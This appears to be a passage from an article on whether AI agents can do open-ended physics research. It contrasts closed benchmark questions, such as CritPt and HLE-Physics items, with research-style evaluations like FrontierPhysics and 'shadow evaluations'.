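A closed question has a definite answer that someone already knows, but researchers have to find the question first. Chandra and colleagues describe theoretical physics as building a theory, asking the right questions of it, and turning those questions into calculations. A benchmark has something to grade only after those steps are done. Even CritPt, which Epoch AI calls a test of "open-ended" problems, gives the model a finished question and checks its answer automatically.

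Chandra and colleagues say that current agents are poor at the earlier steps. When a problem is too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler one that is still interesting, but agents seldom manage this. When asked to propose new problems, they tend to dwell on details a physicist would find dull. Sous reports that over a long project, models drift, forget what they have already established and often can't identify a worthwhile next step. These are impressions from people who use the models a lot, and none of these studies measured them.

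Some of GPT-5.6-Sol's remaining mistakes on closed questions are similar. In one HLE-Physics problem, a projectile explodes in flight. All four of the model's attempts applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed. The rule holds at any single moment, but the fragments can land at different times. The rule itself was correct, but the model didn't check whether it applied. Such an error loses one point in a textbook exercise but could invalidate all the later work in a research project.

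The Yale team also tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. Agents of this type had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics, but they made much less progress in physics and didn't fully solve any of the problems. Near-perfect scores on closed questions therefore don't carry over to open ones. The agents aren't necessarily worse than experts, though, because no expert has solved these problems either. Measuring the gap between them would require both to work on the same new problems with similar time and resources.

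Several groups are trying to build tests that more closely resemble research. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) gives agents whole projects in theoretical, computational and experimental physics, based on work its contributors have done. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade what the agent produces. The researchers tried this with only two papers, both on AI, and titled their summary *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

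Raju doubts that such tests can replace benchmarks. One can keep giving models open research questions, he told Kagan-Kans, "but that's not an evaluation."

Open-ended tests also bring back false negatives that are harder to audit. Researchers who have spent months on one approach for a paper may undervalue a good result from another. A second expert can prove that the grader was wrong about a formula, but two experts may disagree about whether a research project's result is any good, and there is no reference answer to settle it.
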